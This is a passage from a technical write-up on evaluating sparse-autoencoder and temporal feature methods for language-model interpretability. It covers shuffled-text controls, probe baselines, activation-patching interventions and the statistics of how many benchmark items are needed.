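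In a shuffled version of the benchmark, sentence A becomes "Ann Tom from to the key went", which has the same words but no statement about who has the key. Rearranging the other three sentences in the same way gives four different texts, which keep their original labels. The probe trained on intact texts should score about 50% on them. A much higher score would suggest that it responds to the order of certain words rather than to their meaning.

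A second shuffle applies only to methods that use earlier activations when they compute a code, such as TFA and the Persistent SAE. The model reads the intact text, and the researcher then shuffles the activations of the tokens before "with". If the score stays the same, the method did not rely on the order of those activations.

A linear probe on the raw activation at "with" shows how much information was available to the SAE. Bhalla and colleagues included such a probe in their tests of T-SAE. If guessing scores 50%, the raw probe scores 95%, and a probe on the SAE's code scores 80%, then the code has kept (80 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 67% of the raw probe's advantage over guessing. If the raw probe scores only 50%, the item can't be used to compare SAEs, because the model may not have computed the answer by that token. For methods that use several tokens, the fair baseline is an attention probe.

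One baseline is a moving average of word vectors, which gives recent words more weight. A plain average is the same for all four texts, so it cannot be used to tell who has the key. The moving average does show which name and which preposition came last, but Tom has the key in one of the two texts where his name comes last and in one of the two where it comes first. The prepositions are balanced in the same way, so logistic regression on the moving average would still score 50%. A moving average of an ordinary SAE's codes is a harder baseline because those codes already contain context, and a temporal method should outperform it to justify the added complexity.

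**An intervention.** In text B, Ann has the key, so the model should prefer "Ann" as the next word. The researcher changes only the features that the probe relies on, giving them their values from text A and leaving the rest of the activation alone:

x′ = x + D(z_A − z_B), with the difference set to zero for all other features

The predicted effect is a shift from "Ann" towards "Tom". Using the values from text C should have little effect, because Ann has the key there too, although the wording is different.

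The features might encode the next word, "Tom", rather than the fact that Tom has the key. To test this, text B can end with "The key is not with", which makes "Tom" the expected next word. Inserting the features from text A should then make "Ann" more likely if they encode who has the key, but the model should still prefer "Tom" if they encode the next word.

### How many items are enough?

For n independent items and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

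SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 50 items and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 50) = 0.071, or about 7 points. A method that only guesses would score between about 36% and 64% in 95 out of 100 such benchmarks. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from 50% four times out of five would take about 194 items, and reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 625.

The four texts in an item share an object and most of their words, so their results are likely to be correlated. Counting 50 items as 200 independent texts would give a standard error of 3.5 points, which is probably too small. Averaging the four results in each item and treating the item as one observation is safer.

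Testing two methods on the same items helps measure the difference between them more precisely. If each has a standard error of 7 points on separate sets of 50 questions, the standard error of their difference is 10 points. If two equally good methods answer the same 50 questions, and exactly one of them is right on only 10, that standard error is about 6 points. Adding items does not reduce the variation between training runs that Chanin found. To measure that variation, the researcher has to train each dictionary from several random seeds and report how much the results differ.
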